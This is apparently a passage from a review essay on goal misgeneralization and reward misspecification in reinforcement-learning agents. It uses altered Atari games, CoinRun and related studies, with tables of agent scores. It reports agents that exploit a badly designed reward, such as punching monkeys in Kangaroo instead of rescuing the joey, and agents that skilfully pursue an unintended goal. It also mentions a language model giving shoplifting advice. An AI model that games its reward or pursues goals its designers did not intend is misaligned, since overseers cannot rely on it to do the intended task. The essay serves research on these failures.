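The rules in the mixture can use only the conditions that someone has supplied, so if none of these mention the opponent, the rules could not make a Pong agent follow the opponent. But the network learns from rewards, so it could still learn the shortcut and use it whenever it controls the agent. If the rules included both "the ball is above my paddle" and "the opponent is above my paddle", the two conditions would nearly always be true together, so training could put the weight on either, though a person could at least read the weights.

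Mistakes can also enter through the functions behind the conditions. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIL*, point out that "left of" means different things in different games. In Kangaroo, the player must be on the same platform as the ladder for the relation to be useful, while in Seaquest a diver can be to the right at any depth. BlendRL needs a person to write a separate function for each case. GRAIL instead learns the functions during play. It trains the agent to earn rewards while keeping each function close to a language model's general version of the concept, so that "left" stays near its ordinary meaning.

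The second aim is necessary because, as Shindo and colleagues note, functions trained only on rewards often match their names poorly. Someone reading the rule would then think the agent was responding to a ladder on its right when it was responding to something else. This resembles information leakage in concept bottleneck models, and it means a harmless-looking rule could hide a shortcut.

GRAIL's experiments used Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing. In simplified versions of these games, GRAIL matched or beat agents with hand-written concepts. In the full versions, the researchers found a trade-off between earning points and completing the game's main goal. The agents apparently learned their concepts in the simplified versions, so the results from those versions measure how well GRAIL learns an easier game and are not comparable with the zero-shot tests of object channels and ORBiT.

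Such tests are becoming fast enough to run on all of these designs. JAXtari supplies object positions and velocities from its rewritten games, and leaves out hidden quantities such as the time until an enemy reappears. Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO agents with this input completed 100 million steps in under 17 minutes. In an afternoon, a researcher could train Pong agents on planes, absolute positions and relative positions, each with and without the opponent, and test them all on Lazy Enemy. If every agent received equal training, the results would show how much of the difference between a loss by 20 and a win by 17 comes from the form of the input and how much from leaving out the opponent.

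## Wrong cue, wrong goal or wrong reward

The researchers who built these tools often describe the agents as pursuing the wrong goal. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues classify the Pong shortcut as goal misgeneralization. Blüml and colleagues take the lower scores across many games as evidence that agents fail to learn "correctly aligned policies".

These descriptions cover at least three different faults. An agent may do the intended task but rely on a cue that stops working. It may have learned to pursue a different goal well. Or it may do exactly what it is rewarded for, when the designer wanted something else. Pong looks mostly like a wrong cue, and Kangaroo mostly like a wrong reward. The clearest case of a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, which is not an Atari game.

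### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

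To make "capably" more precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through the environment, written τ (tau). Either the agent acts as if to maximize some reward R, or it follows a fixed rule d that serves no particular aim:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d)

Each sum includes every candidate, weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

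Langosco and colleagues checked this on paths through a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed for an agent that kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. They accept that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. Somebody also has to decide which rewards to include. In Pong, if the list includes a reward for staying level with the opponent's paddle, an agent that does so could count as goal-directed.

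Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, and that its behaviour fit some other goal. They provisionally define an agent as capable if a little extra training would teach it to achieve the intended goal much faster than training from scratch. They exclude models that "break" or act randomly, and they don't require the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

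Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, steering skilfully around obstacles but incurring repeated penalties, even though its input included the rewards it had just received. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only its pursuit of the anti-expert as goal misgeneralization.

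### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still ran and jumped well, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

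An agent that ignores the coin still collects it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a similar result. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's average reward.

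"Go to the end of the level" is still an imprecise description of what the agents learned, since they might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these values. The part of the system that chose actions had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

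The same game can also produce a capability failure. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the image's contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees but leaves the goal where it was.

The goal problem was fairly easy to fix. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

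### Telling the three failures apart

| Fault | In the original game | On a suitable variant | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | Does the intended task | Tries the task and fails at it | Make the cue unreliable during training, or remove it |
| Wrong goal | Does the intended task | Skilfully achieves something else, though it could have done the task | Train where the two goals earn different rewards |
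| Wrong reward | Scores well without doing the intended task | Keeps doing what used to pay, even if it no longer does | Change the reward |

A wrong reward is usually the easiest to recognise, because the unwanted behaviour appears before anyone alters the game. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong reward from a wrong goal by how well the agent scores on the reward it trained with. An agent with a badly chosen reward scores highly while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly.

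All three labels depend on knowing what the designer wanted. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had the wrong goal only if the designer cared about lines rather than the colour yellow, and it could not have learned which from the training rewards.

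The boundary between a wrong cue and a wrong goal is harder to draw, because almost any cue can be redescribed as a goal. Shah and colleagues describe an image classifier that had seen wolves only in pictures with snow and labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow. They say one can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. If that is enough to make a shortcut a wrong goal, then almost every shortcut is one, and the term no longer distinguishes the failure in CoinRun from ordinary mistakes.

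Langosco and colleagues offer a better division for reinforcement learning. An agent's capabilities roughly correspond to what it has learned about how the environment works, and its goals to what it has learned about what earns reward. The CoinRun agent handles the jumps and enemies correctly but goes to a place that no longer earns reward.

They also suggest that goal misgeneralization needs a training environment varied enough to produce robust skills. Without that variety, agents tend to memorize simple action sequences that fail when something changes. Most Atari agents train on a single game with the same layout and opponents, so many of their failures are probably failures of capability.

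### Pong: a lost skill or a side-goal?

Most agents that lose to Lazy Enemy miss the ball. Getting the paddle to the ball is the central skill of the game. An agent that moves to the wrong height has misjudged where the ball will arrive, which is a fact about how the environment works. Under Langosco and colleagues' distinction, this is a capability failure, and it fits a wrong cue better than a wrong goal.

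There is a serious case for the opposite view. In their paper on concept bottlenecks, Delfosse and colleagues describe misalignment as the pursuit of a "side-goal" that agrees with the real goal during training but not afterwards, and they treat Pong as an instance. On this reading, the agent has learned to stay level with the opponent, and still does so competently when this no longer wins points. This closely parallels the anti-expert case, because both agents trained alongside another figure whose movements were a reliable guide and did badly when the guide became unreliable.

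If this reading is right, the agent's paddle in Lazy Enemy will wait at the height where the opponent stopped. The losing agents score only a few points per game, which is compatible with that. But an agent that uses the opponent only to locate the ball would go to the same place and miss the same shots, so even recordings of the paddle as the ball approaches could not show which reading is right.

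The agent also hits steep shots that win points. It would have no reason to do this if its only aim were to stay level with the opponent, so staying level is at most a step towards returning the ball.

An agent can learn to treat a step toward a reward as a goal in itself. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers tested them with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

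The equivalent in Pong would be an agent that stays level with the opponent when this serves no purpose, such as while the ball is moving away from the agent. The little evidence available suggests that agents don't do this. The A3C agent that Weitkamp and colleagues studied retreated to a corner after its shot. The program that Kohler and colleagues extracted moved away from the opponent while the ball was on the far side, and it still did worse on Lazy Enemy. Neither was among the agents tested in 2025.

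Researchers could also test whether an agent meets Shah and colleagues' requirement by briefly training an agent from the original game on Lazy Enemy and comparing it with a new agent that starts from scratch. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on Lazy Enemy only from scratch, which shows that agents can learn the variant but not how fast an existing agent would adapt. If the old agent recovered almost immediately, it would count as capable by Shah and colleagues' provisional definition, even though it had been missing the ball. That would strengthen the case for calling the failure goal misgeneralization, provided the agent also followed the opponent's paddle closely.

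Researchers could also test a PPO agent's critic by showing it two images. The paddles would be level with each other in both, but the ball would be about to hit the agent's paddle in one and about to pass it in the other. If the critic gave the miss a much lower value, that would mean it had learned that missing the ball is bad, whatever cue the agent uses to position its paddle. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions disagreed in CoinRun.

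For now, "wrong cue" describes the Pong failure with fewer assumptions than "wrong goal". It assumes only that the agent uses the opponent's position to decide where to move, while "wrong goal" also assumes that the agent would keep following the opponent even if doing so brought no benefit.

### Kangaroo: the reward pays for the wrong thing

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor. According to the game's documentation, she is trying to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. The monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. The player earns points for reaching the joey, but also for collecting fruit and punching monkeys.

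Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys scored 4.5 times higher than pursuing the documented goal. The problem can get worse if training also cuts every reward to 1, as is common in Atari research, because a large bonus for a rescue then counts no more than a punch.

The agents' dependence on the monkeys becomes obvious when an edit removes both the monkeys and the coconuts. The mother can then walk safely to her joey, but none of the six pixel agents in the 2025 study scored more than a trivial amount:

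| Agent | Original game | No monkeys or coconuts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 14,269 | 15 |
| MDQN | 13,588 | 81 |

In the smaller 2024 comparison, people's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200 in this variant, while PPO's fell from 1,838 to 0. Rescuing the joey can evidently earn a lot of points when nothing gets in the way.

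The low scores show that the agents no longer earn the reward they trained on and had not learned to get upstairs reliably. They cannot show whether the agents competently pursue a wrong goal, because an agent cannot show skill at punching monkeys when the game has none. A more informative variant would leave the monkeys in place and start a trained agent just below the joey. If the agent climbed up, it would have the skill but not normally use it. If it went looking for monkeys instead, a wrong goal would be more plausible.

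In Kangaroo, the main fault is in the reward, because the unwanted behaviour already appears in the original game and earns high scores there. Delfosse and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their concept bottleneck paper, which lists Kangaroo under "ill-defined reward" and Pong under goal misalignment. Blüml and colleagues later describe the agents' preference for fighting as misalignment with human goals, which is true but doesn't identify the fault. The JAXtari team report that agents find the same shortcut in their rewritten version of the game. That result is expected if the cause is the scoring, which the rewrite is meant to preserve, rather than a quirk of the emulator.

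The excessive reward for punching is only part of the problem. PPO agents trained from the start without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0, even though punching could no longer distract them, and so did the random player. The joey is far from the starting point and the reward gives almost no guidance on the way up, so an agent that learns by trial and error may never reach the joey by accident and discover that rescuing it is rewarded.

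In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues dealt with the missing guidance by changing the starting position. Their Safe and Close variant has no monkeys or coconuts, and the mother starts at random on the first, second or third floor. Some games therefore begin close to the joey, and agents trained on this variant did learn to reach it. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done with monkeys present, since the variant removed that more rewarding alternative.

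The concept bottleneck paper kept the monkeys and added to the reward. The text describes the extra reward as based on the distance to the joey, but the printed code pays for progress along the route:

```
on the bottom floor and every second floor above it:
    extra = movement to the right
on the other floors:
    extra = movement to the left
extra = extra + upward movement / 5
```

Walking 10 pixels in the right direction earns a reward of 10, and climbing 10 pixels earns 2. Going back loses the same amount, so an agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth on one floor. The guided SCoBots given this reward completed the level in every test, while the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents did not complete it. Delfosse and colleagues later reproduced the result in HackAtari.

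This is good evidence that the agents could learn the intended behaviour, but the extra reward indicated which way to walk on each floor, so they did not have to work out where the joey was or why it mattered. The researchers had also removed some of the guided agents' inputs and actions, so the reward may not fully explain their success. For example, these agents could still punch, but they could not press the punch button and a direction together.

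The scores also complicate the claim that punching earns more points. After only 20 million frames of training, the guided SCoBots, which rescued the joey, averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for the unguided ones. The PPO pixel agent in the 2025 study scored 13,525 after 200 million frames, more than three times as much as the guided SCoBots. Punching seems to be the better strategy only for an agent that has become very good at it. Early in training, the lack of guidance may matter more than the excessive reward for punching.

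### The other altered games

Few of the other failures are clear cases of a wrong goal. Seaquest resembles Kangaroo, because its score favours shooting over rescuing divers. The agents that played no better than chance when their boxer turned red had probably lost track of the boxer, much like the CoinRun agent with altered contrast. Agents that follow a remembered route in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze have learned a skill that works only in the original maze.

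An agent's failure in an easier version of a game doesn't show which fault caused it. An agent that has never seen a stationary car can fail to cross the road when the cars are stopped, even if the only goal it learned was to reach the far side.

### What Atari can show about other systems

Two rules can agree throughout training in any learning system, but the Atari experiments don't show how often this leads to shortcuts in other systems. The agents learned each game with no instructions and no prior experience. A language model trained on text about many subjects and given its task in words may learn different rules. Blüml and colleagues say that findings from such stylized games may not transfer to more complex or realistic settings.

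The Atari studies also don't provide a fair estimate of how common shortcuts are within Atari. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants for their human study partly because most agents did badly on them. Shah and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

Wrong goals and wrong rewards are also hard to tell apart in language models. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when this was harmful, because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the fault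 was in the reward. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, because settling it requires knowing how people rated such answers during training as well as what the model does.

Shah and colleagues would like researchers to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed during training cause goal misgeneralization when they change. JAXtari would make this feasible for Atari games. Researchers could list the fixed features of each game, choose some at random to change before testing any agents, and record what the agents do as well as what they score. They would need both because an agent that wanders about and one that skilfully pursues the wrong object can both score 0.
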